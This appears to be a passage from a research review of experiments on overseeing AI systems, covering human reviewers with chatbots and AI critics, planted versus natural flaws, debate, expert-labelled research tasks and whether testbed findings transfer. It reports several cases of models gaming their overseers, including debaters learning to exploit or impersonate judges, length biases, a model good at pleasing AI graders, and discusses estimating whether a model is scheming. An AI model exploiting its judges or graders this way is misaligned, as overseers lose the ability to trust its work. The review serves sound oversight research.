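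This rule can beat both the person and the chatbot without any checking. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 43 out of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the other 57. She gets about 14 of those right, so she scores 57 alone. The chatbot also scores 57%, and we can assume it does equally well on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If she follows the rule, she gets her own 43 right plus 57% of the other 57, for a total of about 75, which is almost exactly what people with the chatbot scored.

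If she knows a share *k* of the answers and the chatbot is right with probability *m*, the rule's accuracy is

k + (1 − k)m,

which is k(1 − m) higher than the chatbot's. As the chatbot improves, this advantage shrinks towards zero. It can even become a disadvantage if some of what she thinks she knows is wrong.

| Chatbot alone | With the rule, if she is always right about what she knows | With the rule, if she is wrong about a tenth of it |
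|---|---|---|
| 57% | 75% | 71% |
| 80% | 89% | 84% |
| 95% | 97% | 93% |

The rule also lets through every mistake the chatbot makes on questions she can't answer, which are the mistakes oversight is supposed to catch.

The close match with the real score doesn't prove that participants followed the rule. A real chatbot probably does better on the questions people know, which would lower the rule's score. The transcripts are also ambiguous, because people presumably ask more about questions they find hard. Longer conversations would then end in wrong answers more often, even if the questioning helped. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the rule may explain some of the improvement.

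On QuALITY, the length of the conversation showed no relationship with accuracy. The rule would have been little use there, since participants couldn't know the answers to questions about a story they hadn't had time to read. But people with the chatbot still did much better than people alone or the chatbot alone. They checked its claims quickly by asking it for quotes and looking them up in the story. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence of real checking than the MMLU result, although the chatbot helped largely by finding the right passage, as in debates about hidden stories.

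### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments with questions that few participants could answer. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right about 75% of them.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, describes the first experiment in full. The 192 participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to GPT-3.5. They would have done better by accepting its answers. Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before the conversation. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better than the other half on questions the model got wrong.

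People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. This caution helps when the model is wrong but can reduce accuracy when it is right, so the overall result depends on how often the model is wrong. Caution is more useful in ordinary consultancy, where half the answers are wrong, than with a model that is usually right.

Some participants did find real errors. Each person had one question that the model had initially got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, the participant had found a contradiction in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. So questioning the model seems to have worked in about a fifth of the 192 cases.

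In the main experiment, people had more time and could use outside sources. 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave their initial view, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. About half of them also saw six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

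The guidance didn't help. People with it answered 73% of the questions correctly, and people without it answered 74% correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Neither group beat GPT-4, which scored 75% by itself. Scores varied so little from person to person that a benefit of more than about two percentage points is unlikely. Poor guidance may be part of the reason. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for questions that GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

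In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports an existing belief. Many participants counted it as support when they found nothing that contradicted the answer. One concluded that the AI must be right because they had found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

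Someone who searches for problems with an answer and finds none can reasonably become somewhat more confident in it. Suppose she starts out 75% confident in each of GPT-4's answers, and her research exposes one in five of the wrong ones and never casts doubt on a right one. Her confidence should rise to about 79% in the answers she finds no objection to and fall to zero in those she exposes. Her average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 63%, but in the experiment it rose.

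Another possible explanation besides confirmation bias is that websites may repeat the misconceptions that misled GPT-4, in which case even an unbiased search would go wrong. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before researching the question. It also tested only simple forms of help. The researchers stress that their results are not evidence against stronger protocols such as multi-turn debate. However, they knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy.

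### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

One way to limit this bias is to show reviewers what the AI found without telling them what it concluded. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on natural errors. People judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users was accurate, and an AI fact-checker did the same after searching the web. More careful human raters provided the answer key.

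The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. The fact-checker also estimated its confidence from how often 50 attempts at the same sentence agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, people were right more often than the fact-checker (71.3% against 60.5%). Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

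Here the AI answers when it is confident and otherwise defers to people, which reverses the rule from the MMLU experiment. This works only as long as people are better than the AI on the cases it is unsure about. It also needs some known answers at the start, because the researchers used the answer key to choose the 62% threshold.

They then tried nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. People who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided people when the fact-checker was right, but worse when it was wrong. People who saw only its search results and the passages it had selected did better than unaided people when it was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. Showing two opposing analyses, as in a short debate, made no significant difference in either case.

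With the selected evidence, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because the unaided ratings in the comparison were from an earlier round. By a later round, people's unaided accuracy had improved so much that the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the fact-checker's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Help that works for new reviewers may therefore stop working for them after a few months on the job.

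### Flaws in summaries

Careful raters can check whether a sentence is accurate, but it is harder to list everything wrong with a summary or a program, so planted flaws are useful in those cases.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used both planted and natural flaws. They asked people to list everything wrong with summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text, and showed some of them eight critiques from a language model. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, including a set in which they deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to notice.

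The critiques helped with all three. On the misleading summaries, reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without them. On the model's own summaries, they found something to criticise in 78% of cases with critiques and 54% without.

The planted flaws provide the stronger evidence. A reviewer who has just read eight criticisms may accept some that aren't valid, and with natural flaws there is no list to check them against. The researchers did ask the writers of the misleading summaries to judge the reviewers' criticisms, and the writers considered 71% valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't. So the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest, at least on those summaries. But the task wasn't very hard for people, and the researchers warn that success on an easy task might not carry over to a harder one.

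They also asked whether a model can explain all the flaws it notices. To find out, they measured how good the model's answers were under three conditions:

- **Generating:** the model writes one answer.
- **Discriminating:** it writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- **Critiquing:** it writes two answers and a critique of each, and a person keeps the one whose critique reveals the less serious problem.

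If discriminating gives better answers than critiquing, the model can detect some flaws that don't appear in its critiques, so a human reviewer would never learn about them.

The researchers made the same measurements on four synthetic tasks, where a program could check both the answers and the critiques. For example, if a model added 505,579 and 900,050 and got 1,505,629, a valid critique would be that the second digit should be 4. Discriminating and critiquing both beat generating a single answer on every task, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. How the two compared with each other varied by task.

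| Task | What a valid critique names | Which gave better answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | A real flaw, in a person's judgement | Discriminating, by about the same margin at every model size |
| Satisfying a logical formula | A part of the formula that the answer fails | Discriminating |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critiquing |
| School reading comprehension | A wrong answer and the right one | Critiquing |

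(The fourth synthetic task was putting words in alphabetical order.)

A researcher who had tested only addition might conclude that models can explain every flaw they notice, the opposite of what testing only logical formulas would suggest. The results on formulas happened to match those on summaries, but nobody could have known in advance which synthetic task would.

Differences between the tasks affect the comparison. Critiquing has an advantage when the checker is reliable, because the model can offer a criticism it isn't sure of and the checker will reject it if it is wrong. On natural writing, the model may do better at discriminating because it can use clues that aren't flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise the style of a writer who often makes mistakes and mark down that writer's summary without finding anything wrong with it.

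### Inserted bugs and real ones

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, compared planted and natural errors in code. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review Python code from ChatGPT. To get a large supply of known bugs, they paid programmers to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's code. The programmers tested each bug on an existing AI critic and were asked to make sure that the critic missed it in at least one of three reviews.

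The researchers tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which came from real ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had marked down for a clear mistake. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find, partly because the natural set included only bugs that someone had already found.

| | Inserted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| How often did raters prefer the AI's review to a person's? | Over 80% of the time | 63% of the time |
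| Did training alone make the critic more thorough than ChatGPT? | Yes | No, it could be less thorough |
| Did searching through many possible reviews help? | Yes | Yes |
| What happened without inserted bugs in the training data? | The critic did much worse | The critic did much worse |

Results on planted bugs and on natural bugs both indicate that an AI's review is useful, that the search step improves it, and that planted bugs are useful for training. Raters found it easier to agree on which review was better when they had a description of a known bug, so CriticGPT learned from more consistent ratings.

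The results on inserted and natural bugs differ on the size of the benefit and on whether training had improved the critic. A developer who had tested only inserted bugs would have chosen CriticGPT over ChatGPT and might have ended up with less thorough reviews of real code. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. This only partly explains the difference, because CriticGPT had also received less training than ChatGPT overall and was more cautious about reporting problems. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, CriticGPT did better on natural bugs too.

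AI critics also report bugs that don't exist, and critics that report more of these tend to catch more real bugs. On natural bugs, programmers who edited CriticGPT's reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false problems.

People had already caught all the natural bugs, so we can learn little from them about the errors that people miss. The researchers partly filled this gap by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer read its critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without a critique, second reviewers rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Most of these answers weren't code, so CriticGPT's skill seems to have carried over to other tasks. The comparison may overstate that skill, though, because without an answer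 key the researchers couldn't check whether reviewers had accepted invented problems.

A further experiment did have an answer key. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to competition programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Programmers had 20 minutes to pick the working solution without running the code. An early critic did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect that the comparison was uneven, because ChatGPT had made many attempts to produce a working solution while the critic had only one attempt to find the bug. But a supervisor could easily face the same imbalance, with far more effort going into an AI's work than into checking it.

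### Making planted errors more natural

Planted errors can be too easy to spot as well as too hard. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test of AI peer reviewers in which a language model planted contradictions in research papers. People rated 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions as not fitting with the neighbouring sentences. A poor fit should make an error easier to spot, so the AI reviewers, which did poorly on this test, may do even worse on natural errors.

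Planted errors were harder to find than natural ones in code but may be easier to find in papers, so researchers can't correct for the difference by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The difference depends on who planted the errors, how hard they tried to hide them, and which natural errors researchers compare them with.

Even planted errors that pass for natural ones may cover too narrow a range. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people mistook 84% of an AI's faulty programs for students' work and rated the AI's errors as more plausible than real students' errors. The AI mostly made textbook mistakes, such as getting a condition wrong. The students' mistakes were messier, and 28% of their programs didn't fit any of the named error categories. A reviewer trained on the AI's programs would get little practice with these messier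 errors.

In research papers, a planted error can also be too minor to matter. *FLAWS* (2025) avoids this by having a language model list a paper's main claims and then rewrite part of the text to undermine one of them. The method produced about 13,000 errors from 623 papers. But the instructions require every error to be detectable from the text alone, and many natural errors in research aren't. A faulty instrument or a failed experiment that nobody reported may leave no trace in the paper.

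A close match between planted and natural errors doesn't guarantee that a result will transfer either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers inserted mistakes into a model's written steps on multiplication problems to teach it to correct itself. Their program could reproduce nearly all of the model's natural mistakes, but the training still failed. The experiment was about models correcting themselves rather than people reviewing AI, so it is only indirect evidence on oversight.

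### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A reviewer can correctly reject a piece of work and still miss what is wrong with it. Suppose a model tells the tenant that she can leave without a penalty, and she rejects this because she thinks clause 9 applies only to offices. Her verdict is right, because the schedule does impose a charge, but her reason is wrong. If the lease had no such schedule, she would reject a correct answer for the same reason.

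Most oversight experiments record only the verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) compiled *FindTheFlaws*, five collections of questions with long solutions, both correct and flawed, in which experts had marked the errors. They asked eight leading models of 2024 and 2025 whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. Another model then compared each explanation with the expert's.

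The table gives the best model's results on four sets of tasks. The verdict score is F1, which is 1 when a model accepts every correct solution and no flawed ones. The reason score is the share of flawed solutions in which the model identified the error, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

| Task | Verdict (F1) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, with models' natural errors | 0.94 | 80% |
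| Graduate science questions, with errors written by experts | 0.80 | 69% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons | Not scored | 40% |

Ranking the models by verdicts alone could also be misleading. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but it was worse at explaining the flaws.

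The arguments in the last row of the table are the most relevant to critics in debate. They correctly state whether a program works but misidentify what is wrong with it, much as a dishonest critic might attack bad work with an invented objection. The best model spotted the real problem with the argument only 40% of the time. The human comparison score was 26%, which suggests that the experts often disagreed about what was wrong with an argument, so the 40% may understate how well the model did.

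The researchers caution that many of the flaws are artificial and may differ from those a deceptive model, or one trained to win debates, would produce. Telling a real flaw from an invented one requires knowing what the flaw is, and for natural errors that usually means paying an expert to find it.

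## Tests on tasks without an answer key

Experts can usually find the flaw in a medical answer or a faulty program, but even they may be wrong about whether a new AI system is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues examine this question for a plan in which AI agents take over much of the research on making AI systems behave as intended, and each generation of agents helps assess the next. The plan produces an estimate of the probability that the next system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal, and there is no known correct answer to check the estimate against.

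### The problem of validating a stand-in

When developers can't score a task, they can train a model on a similar task that they can score. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, the target task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. The substitute task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is easy to score because the results are already known. A model that predicts them well may have learned what makes models lie, which should help it design new experiments.

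A model could also predict 95% of the results correctly because it has noticed which kinds of question models tend to fail, without understanding when they lie. It would get the same score on the stand-in task as a model that does understand. To tell the two apart, the developer would have to judge the experiments they design, and if she could do that reliably, she wouldn't need the stand-in. The existing tests may also be poor measures of honesty, in which case even a perfect score means little.

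Bowkis and colleagues suggest two solutions. One is a theory of generalisation that can predict how training on the stand-in will affect performance on the true task. The other is a better way of evaluating the true task, perhaps through debate or another oversight protocol. But most of the evidence for those protocols comes from crisp tasks, so the developer would be relying on a second stand-in that she hasn't validated either.

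Under this argument, the developer could still get partial evidence by running a few dozen of the experiments on models she has trained to lie and seeing which designs catch them. However, these models may differ from one that learned to lie by itself. The argument matters more if human judgement errs systematically on many research tasks. Bowkis and colleagues give historical examples of such errors but don't estimate how common they are.

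*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues that AI safety may not be able to wait for later experiments to expose mistaken judgements, as most sciences can. Feedback can be direct, like giving a patient a new drug, or safe, like testing the drug in a petri dish. A developer who wants an AI to make money can move gradually from safe to direct feedback, starting with a virtual trading account and then using a real one. Directly testing whether a very powerful system is scheming means releasing it, which could be catastrophic if it is. The author considers it an open question whether safety research has tasks whose feedback is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

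### Ten papers that share an assumption

Splitting the safety question into parts still leaves some that require judgement. One part might be how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a larger model that wasn't altered in this way. Experts could disagree about that as much as about the whole question, and a mistake would affect every conclusion that relies on the experiment.

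A judge can get every part right and still combine the parts wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the probability of scheming is 50% before the judge reads the papers, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

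Now suppose the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model would produce these results just as often as an honest one. After *n* papers, the odds of scheming are

(0.9 × 2⁻ⁿ + 0.1) : 1.

The first term shrinks with each paper, but the second never does.

| Number of papers | Probability of scheming if the papers are independent | Probability if they share the theory |
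|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

With ten papers, someone who overlooks the shared theory underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 90, even though no paper contains an error. Another 90 papers of the same kind would barely reduce the risk. Testing the theory would help far more. If earlier work had raised confidence in it from 90% to 99%, the same ten papers would leave a risk of about 1.1%.

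The seat puzzle in the first amplification experiment did not have this problem, because correct answers to the parts always gave a correct answer to the whole. In debate, a critic could challenge the shared theory, but only if it noticed that the papers shared one. Bowkis and colleagues expect many such links to go unnoticed, because the agents writing the papers would have the same weights and training data, and the human reviewers would have biases in common. An agent could choose a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but the conclusion would then depend on its choice. The researchers suggest testing agents on predictions about sets of related events, which have an answer key once the events have happened.

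### Expert labels, later research and stronger models

Bowkis and colleagues need fuzzy tasks with known answers for most of the experiments they propose, and they suggest two sources. The first is the sandwiching design, which uses experts' verdicts as the ground truth for non-expert judges. This design would count a protocol as wrong whenever the protocol corrected a mistake that the experts share. The non-experts' errors may also be of a different kind, since non-experts lack knowledge that somebody else has.

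The labels also depend on who the experts are and what they see. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, and takes its labels from reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Those reviewers see each paper's results as well as its proposal, so the researchers also had experts judge some of the proposals without seeing the finished papers. Judged by those experts' labels, Llama-3.3-70B recognised 5% of the weak proposals with a standard prompt and 56% with one the researchers call aggressive, but its recognition of strong proposals fell from 100% to 74%.

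The second source is research that finished after a model's training data ends, so researchers can check the model's answers against results that weren't in that data. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a version of this approach. It gives models the literature up to 2025 and scores their research proposals by how closely they match what the same research communities published in 2026. The more than 90,000 proposals used the communities' tasks and methods but rarely matched their concrete plans.

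A nineteenth-century model would have scored well on this measure by proposing more work on the aether. *IdeaTaste* also reports a blinded expert review, in which the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper got the lowest ratings. This suggests that the models weren't finding good ideas that everyone else had missed, although experts who share their field's blind spots might have rated good ideas just as low. *TastyBench* judges a project by how quickly its paper gathers citations, and says that this measure is probably flawed.

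It is also hard to be sure that a model hasn't seen the research. One figure in *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper from December 2025, though a commenter pointed out that the model had come out in October. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older models, for which more unseen research exists, but those are weaker than the systems people will need to oversee.

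A third option is to treat a stronger model's verdict as the truth, as Google DeepMind's debate-training team suggested. This misses any errors that the models share, and it may reward work for resembling the stronger model's own. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

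### How researchers came to agree on TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert labels and measured how much the experts agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked a researcher's preference between two proposals against the scores of the other pair, who had not joined that researcher's discussion.

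| Judgements included | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Those held with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

On the full set of judgements, the researchers agreed at close to the 50% rate expected by chance. Discussion improved agreement only where a researcher was strongly confident, and that result comes from just 65 comparisons. The benchmark keeps only these confident preferences where the researcher also scored one proposal at least two points above the other. On the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate agreement at 77%. A more common calculation, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

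The "correct" answer in TASTE is therefore one researcher's confident preference, in cases clear enough that colleagues usually agree. Selecting these cases was necessary to get usable labels, but it also removed the pairs that are hardest to judge.

Some of the disagreement had causes other than the fuzziness of the task. In recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, 6% because both found the text confusing and 9% because one didn't know of relevant earlier work. More careful reading could resolve many of these, but it wouldn't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about such things as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a project worthwhile.

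The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other leading models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from chance. These models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Models may have failed partly because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The instructions, which were the same for researchers and models, said not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

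A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had spent enough time or effort to form a considered opinion. The schedule allowed each researcher 150 minutes, including discussion, for 15 proposals for four-month projects, or ten minutes per proposal. The commenter also noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. More thinking raised its score from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest.

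TASTE tests models' unaided judgement, not an oversight protocol. Someone could use its labels to test a protocol such as debate, but the result would be hard to interpret because the labels reflect researchers' preferences. If debate raised a judge's agreement with the labels from 60% to 75%, the judge would have become better at matching those preferences. Whether it had also become better at recognising good research would depend on how often the researchers are right, which is unknown because nobody has carried out all the proposals.

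### Failures that a benchmark can measure

AI agents do much better at safety research when a program can score the outcome. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Success meant a better score on three to five public benchmarks for each behaviour, without a significant loss of general ability.

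For each behaviour, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on larger models, and mostly worked when an AI auditor held longer conversations with the trained models. On all seven behaviours for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

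Chen and colleagues, citing Bowkis and colleagues, explain that this work is comparatively safe to automate because fixes are judged by benchmark scores, so the agents can't succeed by persuading a fallible person. Someone still has to decide whether a better score on a deception benchmark means a more honest model, which is the validation problem again. Some of the benchmarks also use a language model to grade free-form answers, so their scores partly rely on a model's verdict as the ground truth.

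The unseen benchmark and the audits reduce the worry but don't remove it. Methods optimised against a single benchmark didn't generalise, which suggests that a stand-in is safer when it combines several different measures. The researchers propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find, which leaves the fuzziest part of the work to people.

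### Debate about contested claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested debate on judges with strong prior beliefs. The judges were 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Each judge said whether a claim was true, took part in a three-round debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Experts supplied the correct answers after checking the claims against journal articles.

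| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant overall and for judges who accepted the consensus, but not for sceptics (p = 0.2). Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome (lower is better). The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than the debate score but better than the consultancy score.

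These claims are controversial but not very fuzzy, because the researchers deliberately chose ones that reliable sources could verify. They also gave the debaters relevant sources to cite. Unlike the story debates, this experiment used biased judges, but before any debate the sceptics were only about two to four percentage points less accurate than the others. The study is therefore encouraging about people with strong opinions, but it provides little evidence about judges whose beliefs make them wrong most of the time.

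Consultancy was also the weaker kind of baseline, because the consultant had to argue for an assigned answer that was wrong about half the time. According to the published counts, judges reached the right answer in 84% of the sessions where the consultant was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. If those rates held for a consultant that chose its own side, judges would match debate's 70.1% accuracy when the consultant chose correctly about 70% of the time. GPT-4o, which had access to the sources, might well have chosen correctly that often.

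### The hope that skill will spread

Some people expect the problem to shrink as models improve. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as suggesting that training on a wider and wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also make models good at fuzzy ones. Models already write well, although no program can check whether writing is good. *TasteVal* (2026) reports that the best model beat human experts at designing experiments when the designs were judged by a measurable score. Fable 5 also did better on TASTE with more thinking, which is weaker evidence for the same view.

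Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise. People can tell good prose from bad, so developers could train on their feedback directly, and the skill need not have spread from other tasks. *TasteVal* has a similar limitation as evidence, because its experiments had a measurable result. The UK AI Security Institute note distinguishes fuzzy tasks that eventually produce a measurable result from those that don't. A document on company culture is hard to judge, but its effects eventually show up in profits, and a promising idea for making AI more capable eventually shows up in benchmark scores. Developers can reward these results, so skill could plausibly spread to such tasks, but much of safety research has no such result to reward.

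Recent models also show that strong benchmark results don't guarantee strong performance on other tasks. Hong graded six models by hand on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right about the last point, the ability to please graders can carry over from training on graded tasks to other work, along with the skill itself.

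These results measure what models can do unaided, so they are only indirect evidence about whether an oversight protocol would carry over to fuzzy tasks. A model could be too poor a judge of research to work alone and still be a useful critic. But if general training did produce good research judgement, developers would need such protocols less. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a list of research priorities, therefore calls for a benchmark of research advice on which scores don't rise with progress from training on checkable tasks and more computing power. That benchmark would be a good place to test oversight methods, because any improvement would be harder to attribute to better models. It would be poor evidence against the hope that general training will produce good research judgement, since its designers would have deliberately picked tasks on which such progress doesn't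 raise scores.

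## What makes a testbed's results transfer

Researchers have tested oversight methods on eight broad kinds of testbed, and few of the main findings have survived a change of task unaltered.

| Testbed | Why the judge is weak | Baseline | Optimised players? | Measure | Saturated? | Did the finding hold on another task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting problems into parts | Can handle only small parts | Training on correct answers | Yes, by training | Policy accuracy | Yes, on all five algorithmic tasks | Not fully: errors built up in book summaries |
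| Hidden pixels | Sees only a few pixels | Random pixels, later consultancy | Yes, by search | Judge accuracy, later policy accuracy | No, on most images | On other images, yes; with trained judges, no |
| Simulated networks and oversight games | No judge in the simulation; a less capable model in the games | Hand-written reward rules; none in the games | In the simulation only | Theorems proved; win rates | Only the counting game | Simulation untested; trends differed between games |
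| Debates about hidden stories | Cannot read the story | Consultancy | In some studies | Judge accuracy | No | Mostly not, once the judge could see the problem |
| Mathematics, code and logic | Reasons less well | No critic, or open consultancy | In three of four studies | Policy accuracy or macro-F1 | Nearly, on MATH | One critique usually helped; other results were mixed |
| Weak-to-strong training | Is a smaller model | The weak teacher | Yes, by training | Gap recovered | On some datasets | No fix worked on every task |
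| Human reviewers | Lack knowledge or time | Person alone, AI alone | Rarely | Accuracy or flaws found | No | For AI critics, mostly; for chatbots, no |
| Tasks without an answer key | May share the experts' errors | Consultancy, or chance | Rarely | Agreement with experts | No | Too few tests to tell |

### What has carried over

A developer who reads about a successful debate experiment might hope that debate will produce the same gain on her own task, or only that it will still beat consultancy. She might instead expect the same failures, or expect debate to help whenever some condition holds.

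Effect sizes have transferred worst. The best weak-to-strong method that AI agents found recovered 97% of the gap on chat preferences and 47% on code. Effect sizes can change even when the task stays the same. On programming problems, debate's lead over consultancy for the larger Qwen pairing halved when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats the smaller lead as the robust result. The researchers didn't repeat the logic puzzles with simpler instructions, so some of debate's lead on those may also come from how the instructions were worded.

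Rankings of methods have transferred somewhat better. Debate beat consultancy on stories hidden from the judge, on all three groups of tasks in DeepMind's 2024 study, and on six sets of images with a frozen judge. But it had no lead when GPT-4 played the experts or when the image judges learned from the game, and open consultancy sometimes did better than debate. The ranking is most stable, but also least informative, when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

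Judge hacking has the best record of transferring between tasks. A strong consultant found misleading cells in pictures, a Gemini model learned to impersonate its judge, and Qwen models got judges to accept wrong answers to grade-school arithmetic. A bias toward length also recurred. Model judges preferred longer arguments about stories in 2024, and long critiques of mathematics swayed a Gemini judge in 2026. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge compare two solutions instead of marking one, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. Developers often collect ratings for fuzzy tasks as comparisons, so this result is worth testing on those tasks.

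This record is partly due to how weak the claim is. One example on each new task is enough to show that a player may learn to exploit the judge, while showing that debate adds five points would take the same gain on each one. Judge hacking isn't universal either, since selecting the solutions a judge rated highest raised accuracy on ARC puzzles. Its form also varies by task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that judges of logic puzzles mostly went wrong by adopting the solver's view of the puzzle, and judges of code by taking shortcuts. A developer can expect some kind of judge hacking on a fuzzy task, but she can't rely on a list of known tricks to detect it.

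A condition for success would be useful because people could check it before using an oversight method. The best candidate is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Both parts held or failed together in the experiments behind this condition, but DeepMind's 2024 results partly separate them. When the judge was the same model as the debaters and could see everything they could, the debaters had no advantage over it, and debate made it less accurate. When Gemma 7B judged much stronger debaters, which could also read an article it couldn't see, debate didn't help it, presumably because it was too weak to use what they told it.

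That fit is encouraging because the condition came from other tasks and models, but it was found by reinterpreting existing results. The researchers who proposed the condition also warn that it doesn't apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned answers, the kind DeepMind used for that comparison.

### When a method fails on checkable tasks

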